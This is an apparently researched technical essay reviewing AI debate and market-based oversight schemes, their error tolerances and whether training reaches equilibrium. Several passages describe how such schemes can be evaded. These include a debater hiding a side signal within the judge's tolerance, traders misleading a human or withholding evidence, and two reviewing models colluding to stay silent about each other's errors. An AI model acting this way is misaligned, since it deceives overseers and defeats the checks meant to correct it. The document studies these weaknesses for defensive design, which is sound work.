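With a wider tolerance, each dispute would need far fewer judgments. The same proof works for *K* = 1 with a tolerance of 1/40, and the normal approximation then gives about 8,700 judgments. But true claims would win at least 54 per cent of debates and false ones at most 48 per cent, so the developer would need more debates to tell them apart.

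The tolerance also requires honest debaters to predict human opinion almost perfectly. If Alice honestly believes that 75 per cent of people would call a study flawed and the true share is 76 per cent, her error is six times the tolerance and she will almost certainly lose a challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the protocol could work with debaters who predict people's opinions only approximately.

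Random disagreement between judges costs money but doesn't threaten the guarantee. Shared mistakes are different, because the theorem treats the fraction of people who say yes as the correct probability. If three quarters of people would wrongly call a sound study flawed, then under the theorem 0.75 is the right probability to report that the study is flawed.

The Lipschitz condition limits the damage from shared mistakes only if the mistakes are small on every question. With *K* = 1, a judge whose probabilities are all within 0.05 of the ideal ones changes the final probability by at most 0.05. A judge who is perfect on 99 per cent of questions and completely wrong on the rest has a maximum error of 1, so the condition gives no useful limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges who are wrong on a subset of questions as an open problem.

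### Freedom within the tolerance

Because the judge's samples are noisy, the protocol has to accept a range of reports at each step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that a debater can use this range to pursue another goal while the verdict stays correct. In one example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but favors evidence suggesting that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The question was only whether the bridge is unsafe, so the verdict does not test this suggestion.

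The paper measures how much a transcript can reveal about such a side issue. For *K* = 1, shifting every report by less than 1/2,400 keeps Alice's chance of winning within about 1.3 percentage points of the plan's probability of giving a yes. The hidden signal grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift. At 1/2,400, conveying the answer to one yes-or-no question would take on the order of six million steps. The signal is therefore tiny in short debates, but the protocol is meant for very long ones.

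As a partial remedy, the paper proposes a consistency check that lets Bob also challenge the average of Alice's last *N* reports. The judge calculates how far each report is above or below the human answers, and Alice loses if the average difference is at least 1/(4*d*√*N*) in either direction. Honest sampling errors tend to cancel in this average, but a consistent bias remains. With this check, honest reports still win at least 60 per cent of debates when the claim is true, and reports with a consistent bias of 1/(*d*√*N*) or more win less than 1 per cent.

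The check needs a window of 256 steps to be sure of catching a lean of 1/2,400 when *K* is 1. If the judge samples each of these steps as heavily as in an ordinary dispute, the check takes about five billion judgments. It also catches only a lean that keeps the same direction across the window, and smaller leans remain possible.

### Learning from wrong verdicts

The guarantees above assume that debaters already know how to play. During training, debaters have to learn from the judge's verdicts, and wrong verdicts can cause a much larger number of mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who do not yet know which arguments the judge will accept. They see each verdict but never the true answer, and they make a mistake whenever they propose a false answer. For any number *d*, there are problems that cooperating debaters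 can learn with at most *d* mistakes if every verdict is right. If *k* verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *d* × *k*.

The proof uses an example in which one yes-or-no question repeats and there are 4*d* possible arguments. If the true answer is no, the judge always says no. If it is yes, exactly one argument gets the judge to say yes, and the debaters don't know which one. With *d* = 10 there are 40 arguments, and the debaters can try two in each round, so 20 rounds are enough to test them all. If they alternate between proposing yes and no during those rounds, they make ten mistakes.

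Now suppose the judge wrongly says no the first five times the decisive argument comes up. The debaters can rule out an argument only after trying it six times, so they need 120 rounds and make 60 mistakes if they alternate as before. If yes and no are equally likely at the start, any strategy makes at least 30 mistakes on average.

Lechner and colleagues also give a randomized strategy that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average for any such problem, so the growth with *d* × *k* is correct up to a constant factor.

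Ordinary online learning is much less sensitive to errors than debate. In each round, the learner makes a prediction and then sees the right answer, except in *k* rounds where it sees a wrong one. It makes at most about *k* + √(*kL*) + *L* mistakes, up to constants on the last two terms, where *L* measures how hard the problem is. If *L* is 10, *k* is 1,000 and the constants are 1, that is about 1,100 mistakes. In debate, *d* × *k* would be 10,000 for *d* = 10 and the same *k*. Over a long run, the ordinary learner's error rate approaches the share of wrong answers it sees, while the debaters' error rate can stay many times higher than the share of wrong verdicts.

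This is a worst-case result, in which every wrong verdict falls on the decisive argument. If the judge erred at random 5 per cent of the time, trying each argument twice would miss the decisive one only once in 400 cases. A few more tries would expose any argument the judge had accepted by accident.

Frequent random errors can still ruin learning. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, three of the four possible pairs of arguments lead to the right verdict. If the judge applies the rules correctly, debaters who choose arguments at random and propose the most common verdict so far make fewer than nine mistakes in total, on average. But if the judge gives the wrong answer in a random third of rounds, only half of all verdicts are right, so they carry no information and the debaters are wrong half the time however long they train.

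The theorem assumes that the debaters cooperate to learn the truth. Its lower limit on mistakes also applies to debaters who oppose each other, because a cooperating pair could always imitate them.

### Which errors repetition and stability can absorb

One could reply that nobody should rely on a single judgment or a fragile argument. Chen and colleagues argue that a result isn't very meaningful if a few mistakes could reverse it, since people make mistakes anyway. Repeated judging protects against some errors, and stable arguments protect against others.

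A majority vote among several judges reduces independent errors. If each judge has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority vote of nine is wrong only about once in 1,100 cases. But when most people share a misconception, adding judges makes a wrong verdict more likely. If 60 per cent of people hold the misconception, a majority vote of nine gives the wrong verdict 73 per cent of the time, and a vote of 101 does so 98 per cent of the time. Voting also doesn't help against a misleading argument that works on most people, since every judge sees the same argument.

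Stable arguments can tolerate some shared errors. Buhl and colleagues describe debate as a shortcut to an impractical process that would examine every argument and put every final question to a judge. At best, debate gives the same answer as that process, so it tolerates the same errors. In the earlier example with 40 supporting studies, the judge could be wrong about any nine of them without changing the conclusion.

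Stability also limits how much small errors on every question can change the top-level probability, but the limit loosens with each level of subclaims. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, an error of 0.001 in every final probability can change the top-level probability by up to 0.064, and an error of 0.01 by up to 0.64. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who designed prover-estimator debate, say people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise subclaims.

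Neither remedy works if Alice can choose evidence that the judge is wrong about. Suppose there are 1,000 studies and the judge wrongly believes that 100 of them support her conclusion. She can cite 40 of those, and her argument will look just as stable as an honest one. Fixing the list of studies before the debate, or drawing it at random, would make this much harder.

Irving proposes a more general defence. If the developer believes that people are wrong on at most 1 per cent of some known set of questions, Bob can replace up to 1 per cent of the judge's answers to them with whatever he likes. With debaters of unlimited power, Alice can then win only with an argument that survives every possible set of replacements.

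This requirement is hard to meet. If the set contains 10,000 questions, Bob can overrule 100 answers, more than enough to defeat an argument from 40 studies. If an argument relies on a majority of answers and all of them favour Alice, it would need more than 200 answers to survive.

Bob can't list his decisions for every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of him before the debate and asking that copy whether it would overrule a given answer. The developer can test the copy on randomly chosen questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many answers. But Bob must work out in advance which answers will matter. Irving also says it is less clear what happens when the debaters have limited computing power.

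In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how a developer could measure the judge's error rate when many of the questions have no known answers. He also worried that Bob could overrule every question relevant to a given claim, because those questions may be a very small share of the whole set. Irving replied that a larger team with more time and expertise can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would help estimate the error rate. Otherwise, the developer could raise Bob's allowance until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little. That would show how much protection the developer can add without stopping progress, but not whether the judge's real error rate is within the allowance.

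## Do market-based schemes stay honest when traders and prices are approximate?

An ordinary prediction market gives traders a good reason to be honest but only a weak reason to correct small errors. A trader who changes the price once does best by moving it to their true belief, but if the correction would earn less than it costs to make, the price stays wrong. Market schemes for AI oversight also often lack an outside event to settle the bets, so the traders' own arguments help decide who gets paid.

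### Paying for improvements to a forecast

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a public forecast that anyone can change. Once the outcome is known, each person who changed the forecast receives the score of their new forecast and pays the score of the one it replaced. Under the logarithmic score, a trader who moves the probability of an event from *q* to *r* receives *b* ln(*r*/*q*) if the event happens and *b* ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*)) if it doesn't. The organizer chooses *b*, which scales the payments.

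The trader can't change *q*, so only the score of the new forecast matters, and the logarithmic score makes honesty the best choice. A trader who believes *p* and moves the price there expects a profit of

*b* × [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))].

The expression in brackets, the *relative entropy* between *p* and *q*, equals the expected loss from misreporting under the logarithmic score. With *b* = 1, a trader who believes the probability is 0.7 and finds a price of 0.5 expects to earn 0.082.

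Because each trader pays off the one before, the organizer pays only the difference in score between the first forecast and the last. For a yes-or-no event that starts at 0.5, this is at most *b* ln 2, or about 0.69*b*, however many people trade. The organizer can also run the same scheme as an automated market maker, which sells shares that pay 1 if the event happens and raises the price as people buy.

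The guarantee covers each trade separately. Suppose the trader who believes 0.7 first lowers the price from 0.5 to 0.4, and others take this as evidence of a lower probability and lower the price to 0.3. The trader expects to lose 0.10 on the first move but to earn 0.34 by then raising the price from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected total is 0.24, almost three times that of an honest trade.

### When a correction isn't worth making

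Suppose that trading costs *c*, which might include the computation a model needs to form its belief. The relative entropy is always at least 2(*p* − *q*)², so a trader stays out only if 2*b*(*p* − *q*)² is at most *c*. The price can therefore differ from that trader's belief by at most

√(*c*/(2*b*)).

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.02, this is 0.1. A model whose trading profit is up to 0.02 below the best possible because of optimization error may also leave the price 0.1 away from its belief.

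The limit is nearly exact in the middle of the range, where a trader who believes the probability is 0.599 would leave a price of 0.5 unchanged. The market is more accurate near certainty, where a trader who believes it is 0.99 would correct any price below about 0.955.

Larger payments reduce the error slowly. Cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 at the same trading cost requires a *b* of 100, which raises the organizer's maximum loss from 0.69 to 69. If the error comes from imperfect training, larger payments may not help, because the shortfall can grow with the rewards.

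The price can be much further from what the traders know collectively than from what any one of them knows. Suppose eight traders each hold an independent piece of evidence that would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.55. Each would earn 0.005 by trading, so if trading costs 0.02, nobody trades. The price stays at 0.5, although the eight pieces together imply a probability of 0.83. Hanson leaves transaction costs out of the calculations and expects trading to continue until nobody wants to change the forecast, but in this example nobody wants to change it even though it is still 0.5.

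Approximation by the market maker causes a different problem. Hanson's rule can cover every combination of several events without a larger subsidy, but keeping all the prices consistent is NP-complete in the worst case. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) warns that errors in its probabilities could turn the market maker into a money pump. Suppose the market maker prices rain on Monday at 0.50, rain on both Monday and Tuesday at 0.30, and rain on Monday only at 0.25. A trader can sell the last two for 0.55, buy the first for 0.50 and keep 0.05 whatever the weather. As in the approximate auctions, the trader profits from the mechanism's mistake, and the trade reveals nothing about the trader's beliefs.

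### Betting on what a human will believe

In Hubinger's market-making proposal, a human's final opinion settles the market instead of an outside event. One model, the predictor, forecasts this opinion. Another, the trader, keeps writing arguments to move the forecast until it stops changing. The human then reads all the arguments and, for a yes-or-no question, states a probability. The developer scores every forecast against that probability and rewards the trader for how far each argument moved the forecast.

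The trader resembles someone who can both bet on an event and influence it. Suppose a "yes" share costs 0.6. If an action would raise the event's probability to 0.9, spending a dollar on "yes" shares beforehand yields an expected profit of 50 cents. If another action would lower the probability to 0.3, spending a dollar on "no" shares at 0.4 yields an expected profit of 75 cents. In the proposal, the available actions are arguments, so a price that stays at 0.6 suggests that no available argument would change the probability much.

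Market making is meant to keep the trader honest by making lies ineffective. If a false argument moves the prediction, the trader can earn a reward in the next round by exposing it. *AI safety via market making* suggests letting the trader question a saved copy of itself from the earlier round. Once the lie is exposed, the human disregards it. The predictor learns that lies don't affect the final answer, so its predictions stop responding to them.

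This requires the trader to be *myopic*, meaning it maximizes only the reward for its current argument. A trader that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each. The proposal also shares a problem with debate, since some false arguments may convince people more than any true reply does.

Predictions may stop changing because the trader is weak. If the best argument it finds moves the prediction by 0.05, and its reward may be 0.10 below the best possible, an argument it missed could move the prediction by 0.15. A developer who watches only the predictions can't distinguish this from a real equilibrium.

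### Objections to market making

The discussion below *AI safety via market making* raises several doubts about whether training would reach the honest equilibrium, and one commenter argues that there may be no stable equilibrium to reach. Suppose someone flips 100 coins, and the human estimates the number of heads by counting those the trader reveals and adding half the coins still hidden. If the predictor gives the true total immediately and never changes it, the trader earns nothing. The trader does better by revealing random coins some of the time, because the predictor then can't know which coins the human will see, and its prediction has to move by half a head with each new coin.

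Hubinger replied that such a trader is not myopic in the intended sense, because its choices depend on how its habits affect the predictor's training. The commenter doubted that ordinary training would produce this stricter myopia, and Hubinger agreed that it would need an additional constraint. The example also shows how small the incentives become near the honest equilibrium. Once the predictor stops responding, no argument earns the trader anything, so training no longer rewards the trader for the corrections that make lies unprofitable.

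The same commenter objected that the human must reach the right answer from the arguments alone. If a person can add only two numbers at a time, summing 1,000 numbers takes about 1,000 arguments, while a debate needs only about ten rounds, as in the earlier prime-counting example.

Hubinger addressed this by letting the trader cite the predictor's answers to smaller questions, such as the sum of each half. The human then needs only one addition to get the total, provided those answers are right. But if the predictor gets each of the 999 additions right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that they are all right is only 37 per cent, so the human may reach a different total even when the predictor's total is correct. The citations can also be circular. The trader could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's belief that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that belief by citing 8 − 5 = 2.

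Another commenter asked about questions that take much longer to settle than any in training. The example was asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns what people believe at that point, which may be far from what they would eventually conclude. Hubinger would instead stop when the predictions converge, but said nobody knows how a model trained this way would handle questions that need more time.

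### Paying for better decisions

A buyer can't judge a piece of information without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they have no reason to pay. One solution is to send a language model to inspect the offers and pass on only what it buys. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a *recursive inspection protocol*, in which this model can also buy information about the offers, such as a fact-check, then information about that information, and so on to a fixed depth. Everything it buys remains available for the final decision.

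Suppose one seller says raw legumes are toxic and another says rice is unhealthy. The model consults a third seller about these offers and is told that boiling removes the toxins. A buyer who used the third fact only to choose between the offers would eat rice, but one who kept it would boil the legumes. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before seeing the offers, an ideal reasoner expects to do at least as well under this protocol as under any other that relies only on purchased information.

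The protocol suits sellers who already have their information. For training a model that must generate information at some cost, the same paper generalizes market making into a *marginal-value mechanism*. A copy of the model tells the human something, and the human records what they would now do. Other copies with the same knowledge take turns adding messages until one expects to earn more by staying silent. The human then uses everything they have heard to estimate how much each message improved the decision, and each copy earns that improvement minus the cost of its message.

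This addresses the earlier example, in which a claim raises the human's probability for an event from 0.1 to 0.4 and its context lowers it to 0.2. Suppose the human reports a probability and gets a logarithmic score. If the first copy gives only the claim and the second adds the context, the human ends up at 0.2 and sees that moving from 0.1 to 0.4 was a mistake. Judged by that final probability, the first copy loses 0.047 and the second earns 0.092. The first copy would have earned 0.044 if it had given the claim and the context together.

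However, the first copy earns 0.31 from the claim alone if nobody adds the context. It therefore does better by misleading the human unless a correction follows at least 75 per cent of the time. If the context costs more than 0.092 to produce, or the second copy's optimization error exceeds 0.092, the correction may never come.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's theorem describes a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which every copy makes its best choice after anything the earlier copies might have said. The first copy sends a message that no later copy can profit from adding to, and all the others stay silent. If several messages meet this condition, the first copy chooses the one that looks most valuable to a human who has seen nothing else. The number of copies must have no fixed limit, because a fixed group could cooperate to raise its total reward at the human's expense.

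That message need not be the best one for the human. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's counterexample, a decision-maker chooses between two actions and initially prefers the first. One message correctly shows that the second action is better by 1, another appears to refute it, and a third would answer the refutation. Sending either of the first two messages reduces the sender's payoff very little, but sending the third reduces it by 100. If the first copy sends the correct message, the second copy gains about 1 by refuting it. A third copy would gain only 1 by answering the refutation, so it sends nothing. The first copy therefore expects to lose 1 and sends nothing either, and the decision-maker takes the worse action.

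Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope for a result of the form

value of the equilibrium message ≥ value of the best message − ε,

where both values take account of everything the model knows and ε measures the cost of defending the correct information. They have not proved such a bound. Even if they did, it would be useful only when defending the truth costs less than the decision is worth. In the counterexample ε would be about 100, but the decision-maker can't lose more than 1.

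### Markets that choose an action

In a *decision market*, traders forecast the result of each available action, and the organizer uses these forecasts to choose one. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the organizer can score only the forecasts for the chosen action, because nobody finds out what the other actions would have led to. This can make some actions more profitable than others for a trader.

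Suppose action A has a price of 0.7, meaning a 70 per cent chance of success, and action B has a price of 0.5. A trader agrees with A's price but believes B's chance is 0.6. If the organizer always takes the action with the highest price, honestly raising B's price to 0.6 earns the trader nothing, because the organizer still chooses A. The trader can instead lower A's price to 0.55 and raise B's to 0.6. The organizer then chooses B and never scores the false forecast for A, and with *b* = 1 the trader expects to earn 0.020.

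The organizer can remove this incentive by taking every action with some positive probability and dividing each score by the probability of the action taken. If the organizer takes B one time in 100, forecasts for B count 100 times as much when that happens, so they have the same average effect as if the organizer always took B. The honest correction now earns 0.020 on average, while the false forecast for A loses 0.047.

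The incentive is exact but very noisy. In the rare cases when the organizer takes B, the trader gains about 18 or loses about 22 from the honest correction. The random variation in the trader's average payoff takes about 10,000 decisions to become as small as the payoff itself, compared with about 100 if the organizer always took B. A model that learns from these rewards would therefore need far more experience. The organizer must also be willing to take the action that looks worse, which is unacceptable if that action could be disastrous.

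*Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that an organizer can avoid forecasts by asking a single expert to recommend an action. An organizer who wants the highest expected value need only pay the expert a fixed share of the result. With a share of 1 per cent, recommending an action that is worse by 1 costs the expert 0.01, and this small honesty margin is the expert's only incentive to identify the best action.

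### Markets that pay for evidence

A price doesn't show why traders made their trades, and many questions have no set date when the answer will be known. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a version of Hanson's rule that also pays for evidence. Its main example is a market where traders bet on which language model is better at some task, and the evidence consists of test questions.

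The market lowers *b* as good evidence accumulates. Logarithmic scores are never positive, so a smaller *b* makes the score less negative, and the trader who supplied the evidence receives the difference. If evidence reduces *b* by 0.05 while the price is 0.5, the supplier expects to earn 0.035 without taking a side. At a price of 0.99, the supplier expects to earn only 0.003 from the same reduction. Hossain and colleagues don't consider whether these payments would cover the cost of finding evidence, because they assume that traders already have it.

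A smaller *b* also means traders gain less by correcting a wrong price. If *b* falls from 1 to 0.25, a trading cost of 0.02 can leave the price off by 0.2 instead of 0.1. But the evidence is public, so later traders may form better beliefs with less effort.

Reporting one's true belief and all one's evidence is a dominant strategy when an outside event settles the market, but only approximately dominant when the evidence itself does, because traders can then influence the result by withholding some of what they know. In the second case, the market collects *K* pieces of evidence, calculates the fraction θ that supports each alternative, and draws the winner at random with probabilities proportional to *e*^(θ/τ), where τ is a *temperature* that the organizer chooses.

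A high temperature reduces each trader's influence but makes the result more random. If model A answers 90 per cent of the test questions correctly and model B answers 50 per cent, A wins 98 per cent of draws at a temperature of 0.1 but only 60 per cent at a temperature of 1. A trader who holds 50 of the 1,000 pieces of evidence can change their own estimate of A's chance of winning by withholding evidence, but by at most 0.25 at the lower temperature and 0.025 at the higher one.

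Hossain and colleagues prove that for any ε, some temperature is high enough that no trader can gain more than ε by withholding evidence. Their formula gives very high temperatures. With two alternatives, an initial *b* of 1, a trader who holds 5 per cent of the evidence and an ε of 0.01, the temperature is about 21. At that temperature, A would win only 51 per cent of draws even if it answered every question correctly and B answered none correctly. A trader who knew in advance how all the evidence would turn out could earn at most about 0.001 from that knowledge, so a trading cost of 0.01 would stop anyone from trading on their beliefs. The formula is cautious, so a lower temperature might be enough, but traders still earn less from accurate beliefs as the temperature rises.

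*Markets That Explain Themselves*, published by Gensyn, where two of the paper's authors work, acknowledges this tension. It answers that users can ignore the random draw and read the verdict from the evidence, for example by choosing the model with the most correct answers. This is reasonable if traders submit everything they have. The payments for evidence do not vanish at a high temperature, because they are largest when the outcome is uncertain.

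The theorem covers withheld evidence but not fabricated evidence. To catch fabrication, Hossain and colleagues propose that a language model judge each submission. Traders who disagree with a ruling stake money on a challenge, which the same model decides. The researchers rejected having other participants check the evidence, because those participants may have bets of their own. If the judge accepted false evidence, whoever submitted it would be paid and the evidence would influence the result. The researchers concede that the judge remains a central point of failure.

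### Experiments with language models

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested a simplified version of Hubinger's procedure, without any training, on 16 models and five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The same model played both roles, and they prompted the trader to write one sentence that would move the prediction as far as possible without making anything up. They stopped each run after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of each other, which they treated as an equilibrium.

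The table shows how much more accurate the final prediction was than the first, in percentage points. The average weights the five sets of questions equally.

| Model | Average change | Worst set | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | +0.8 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | +1.7 | −0.5 | +3.7 |
| **GPT-4.1 nano** | +5.9 | +2.5 | +7.9 |
| **gpt-oss-20b** | −1.2 | −3.0 | +1.1 |
| **gpt-oss-120b** | −0.8 | −3.3 | +0.5 |
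| **Qwen3 0.6B** | 0.0 | −1.5 | +1.2 |
| **Qwen3 1.7B** | +5.6 | +2.5 | +7.7 |
| **Qwen3 4B** | +10.5 | +6.3 | +19.0 |
| **Qwen3 8B** | +14.0 | +11.3 | +18.2 |
| **Qwen3 14B** | +8.3 | +2.8 | +20.1 |
| **Qwen3 32B** | +4.0 | +0.2 | +5.8 |
| **Qwen3 235B** | +6.5 | +0.4 | +13.0 |
| **Llama 3 1B** | −0.2 | −1.8 | +1.5 |
| **Llama 3 3B** | +2.1 | −1.6 | +9.2 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | −0.4 | −3.5 | +1.3 |
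| **Llama 3 70B** | +3.9 | −1.6 | +17.0 |

Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models gained most because they reason well enough to use the arguments but are uncertain enough to benefit from them. The comparison with the first prediction doesn't show how much of the gain came from the trader, since a model might also improve by reconsidering its answer without one.

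These results provide little evidence about incentives. No model received a reward, so none could learn that misleading arguments earn rewards. The instruction not to make anything up also ruled out the most obvious form of dishonesty, and no human opinion settled the market. The stopping rule was loose too. It counts predictions of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 as an equilibrium, even though the answer has just changed from no to yes and the probability is still rising. Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* describes an earlier toy version, which also left out reinforcement learning.

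Later work on other mechanisms suggests that developers can't assume agents will behave truthfully. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that whether agents reported truthfully depended on the model.

Truthful reporting may not be in an agent's interest. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a simulation by Aldridge in which shopping agents compete for ten pairs of headphones. Each agent turns a customer's wishes into weights on six features, and the mechanism works with a simplified version of these preferences. The simplification looked adequate for the full catalogue of 24 products. But for the ten on sale, truthful reporting was not a best response. The margin in its favour was 0.26, and the test for safe approximation required more than 140.8. The allocation still gave agents an average gain of 19.4, compared with about zero under random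 assignment, so a developer who looked only at the results could easily have missed the incentive to lie.

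## Does training reach the equilibrium that the guarantee describes?

The guarantees don't ensure that training reaches an equilibrium. A theorem about equilibria describes how two models behave once neither can gain much by changing its strategy, but training may never bring them there. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looks for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a process with enough data, training time and network capacity will give a system some property. Its research agenda pairs these proofs with separate evidence that the process will converge. Most of that evidence is still missing for debate.

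### Circling the equilibrium

In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the opponent if the choices agree and loses 1 if they differ. If the matcher plays heads with probability *x* and the opponent with probability *y*, the matcher earns (2*x* − 1)(2*y* − 1) on average, and the opponent earns the negative of that. In the only equilibrium, both players play heads with probability 1/2.

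Suppose both players learn by gradient steps, each shifting its probability in the direction that raises its own reward. The slope of the matcher's reward is 4(*y* − ½), and the opponent's is −4(*x* − ½). With a step size of 0.025, each step adds 0.1 × (*y* − ½) to *x* and subtracts 0.1 × (*x* − ½) from *y*. The table shows how the players move from a start close to the equilibrium.

| Steps | Matcher plays heads | Opponent plays heads |
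|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| **16** | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| **32** | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| **47** | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| **63** | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The matcher plays too many heads, so the opponent shifts to tails, the matcher follows, and the opponent shifts back. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01, so the players spiral outwards. After about five circles, one of them plays the same side every time. Smaller steps slow the outward drift, but the players still circle.

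Their average play is much closer to the equilibrium. Over the first circle, the matcher's average probability of heads is 0.50 and the opponent's is 0.51. This is an instance of a general result about *regret*, the extra reward a player would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round. A *no-regret* method makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero whatever the opponent does, and taking gradient steps that gradually get smaller is one such method. If both players in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, use no-regret methods, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) cites Freund and Schapire (1999) for this theorem.

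To prove this, suppose the matcher earned an average of *v* per round and neither player's average regret exceeds *r*. No strategy earns the matcher more than *v* + *r* against the opponent's average play, and the matcher's average play earns at least *v* − *r* against any strategy. If both play their averages, the matcher can therefore gain at most 2*r* by switching strategies, and the same holds for the opponent.

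A developer normally deploys the final model, not the average of all the models from training. Deploying the average would mean saving many copies and picking one at random for each question. If the average lies on 5 per cent of questions, the model may have been honest for the first 95 per cent of training and lied on every question after that, so the deployed model would always lie. The earlier game with costly checking also has circular incentives, so it could produce such swings between honesty and lying.

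Long training doesn't necessarily bring agents to the equilibrium. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) reports simulations of agents that learn over 100,000 rounds, with 30 runs for each of two ways of exploring. In the median run, the agents appeared to agree at least 98 per cent of the time. But a check of every single-move deviation found that in every run an agent could gain at least 0.099 by changing its behaviour. Some of this gain came from exploration, since the agents always kept some chance of trying each action. When each agent's random choice was replaced with its most likely action, only three of the 60 runs passed the check. Average agreement was also lower after 100,000 rounds than after 8,000.

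### Nearly an equilibrium, but far from any

Even if training brings both models to an approximate equilibrium, they may behave completely differently than they would in an exact one. In an invented example, two models review each other's work for 100 rounds, and each can report the other's errors or stay silent. The table gives their rewards for one round, with model A's first.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
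|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | 0, 0 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| **A stays silent** | −0.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

In every exact Nash equilibrium, both models report in every round. Otherwise, there would be a last round in which one of them might stay silent. That model would gain 0.5 by reporting instead, and the other could not punish it, because both report in all later rounds anyway.

Suppose that each model stays silent until the other reports, and from then on always reports. Then neither ever reports. A model's best deviation is to report only in round 100, when it is too late for the other to respond. This gains it 0.5 in total, or 0.005 per round. The models are within 0.005 of an equilibrium, yet they cover up every error, and each earns 1 per round instead of 0.

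In a zero-sum game, the players can't both profit from collusion, which rules out part of this problem. Every such game with finitely many strategies has a *value*, which is the highest average reward the first player can guarantee itself and also the lowest the second player can hold it to. In an approximate equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy, the first player's average reward is within ε of that value.

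Players can be close to equilibrium in payoff while their strategies are far from the equilibrium strategies. If the players of matching pennies bet 0.01 instead of 1, the exact equilibrium is still an even mix, but when both always choose heads, neither can gain more than 0.02 by switching. At a stake of zero, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) shows, using games scaled in this way, that an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can make the equilibrium that a standard solver returns jump from an even mix to a single move. For the same reason, when honesty and dishonesty earn almost the same, small biases in a judge's scores can decide where training ends up.

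### Which games are easy to solve

Every game with finitely many players and strategies has a Nash equilibrium, but finding one may take far too long. Buzaglo and colleagues note that the problem is *PPAD-complete*, which means it is among the hardest in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. Researchers know of no fast algorithm for PPAD-complete problems. A training method that quickly found an equilibrium in every game could be used to solve every problem in PPAD quickly, which is a good reason to doubt that gradient descent can find one quickly in every game.

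Two-player zero-sum games are easier because a player can plan for the worst case without working out what the opponent wants. The player looks for the mix of strategies with the highest guaranteed reward, which is a linear program with one constraint for each strategy the opponent might play. In matching pennies, the matcher plays heads with probability *x* and maximizes the guaranteed reward *v* such that 2*x* − 1 ≥ *v* (the opponent plays heads) and 1 − 2*x* ≥ *v* (the opponent plays tails). The solution is *x* = ½ and *v* = 0. Computers can solve such programs quickly if someone can list all the strategies, but nobody can list them for debate because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different 1,000-bit statements.

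### Games with too many strategies to list

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, ask whether players can reach an equilibrium without listing their strategies. They give each player a *best-response oracle*, a hypothetical device that returns the strategy that would have earned the most against everything the opponent has done so far. A language model that is good at finding winning arguments would serve as this oracle.

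An exact oracle isn't enough. A player who always uses the best response to the past is predictable, and in matching pennies an opponent who anticipates each choice wins every round. The researchers therefore use a *smooth* oracle, which adds random noise to each strategy's past total before choosing the highest. With *N* strategies and *T* rounds, a player who follows this oracle has an expected total regret of at most about

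√(*T* ln *N*),

up to a constant factor, so the average regret per round is about √(ln *N*/*T*). Without the noise, earlier work shows that in general no efficient method can avoid a regret that grows with √*N*.

The logarithm greatly reduces the number of rounds needed. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible statements, ln *N* is only 693. If the constant is 1, an average regret of 0.01 takes about seven million rounds. That may be feasible, but the honesty margins in debate are often much smaller. The version of prover-estimator debate that tolerates an error of 0.0002 would need a regret of about 0.0001 from each player, which takes about 70 billion rounds.

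Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are calculated as if a strategy were a single statement. A debater who replies to the opponent needs a plan for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ statements the opponent might make. The logarithm of the number of such plans is 693 × 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes the bound useless without further structure.

The oracle is a bigger assumption, because Chen and colleagues count each call to it as one unit of time, however hard it is to find the best response. But the obfuscated arguments described earlier are a problem because no debater can feasibly find the best reply. The method shows how to reach an equilibrium only when best responses are easy to find. It also assumes that the payoff table is the same in every round, but in training the question keeps changing.

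A small experiment tested whether noise helps in actual debates. GPT-3.5 models debated 100 reading-comprehension questions, with noise added in three different ways. The best method raised the share of correct verdicts (one-tailed p = 0.045), but this is weak evidence because the experiment made three comparisons. The experiment did not train the models, so it does not show whether debaters converge during training.

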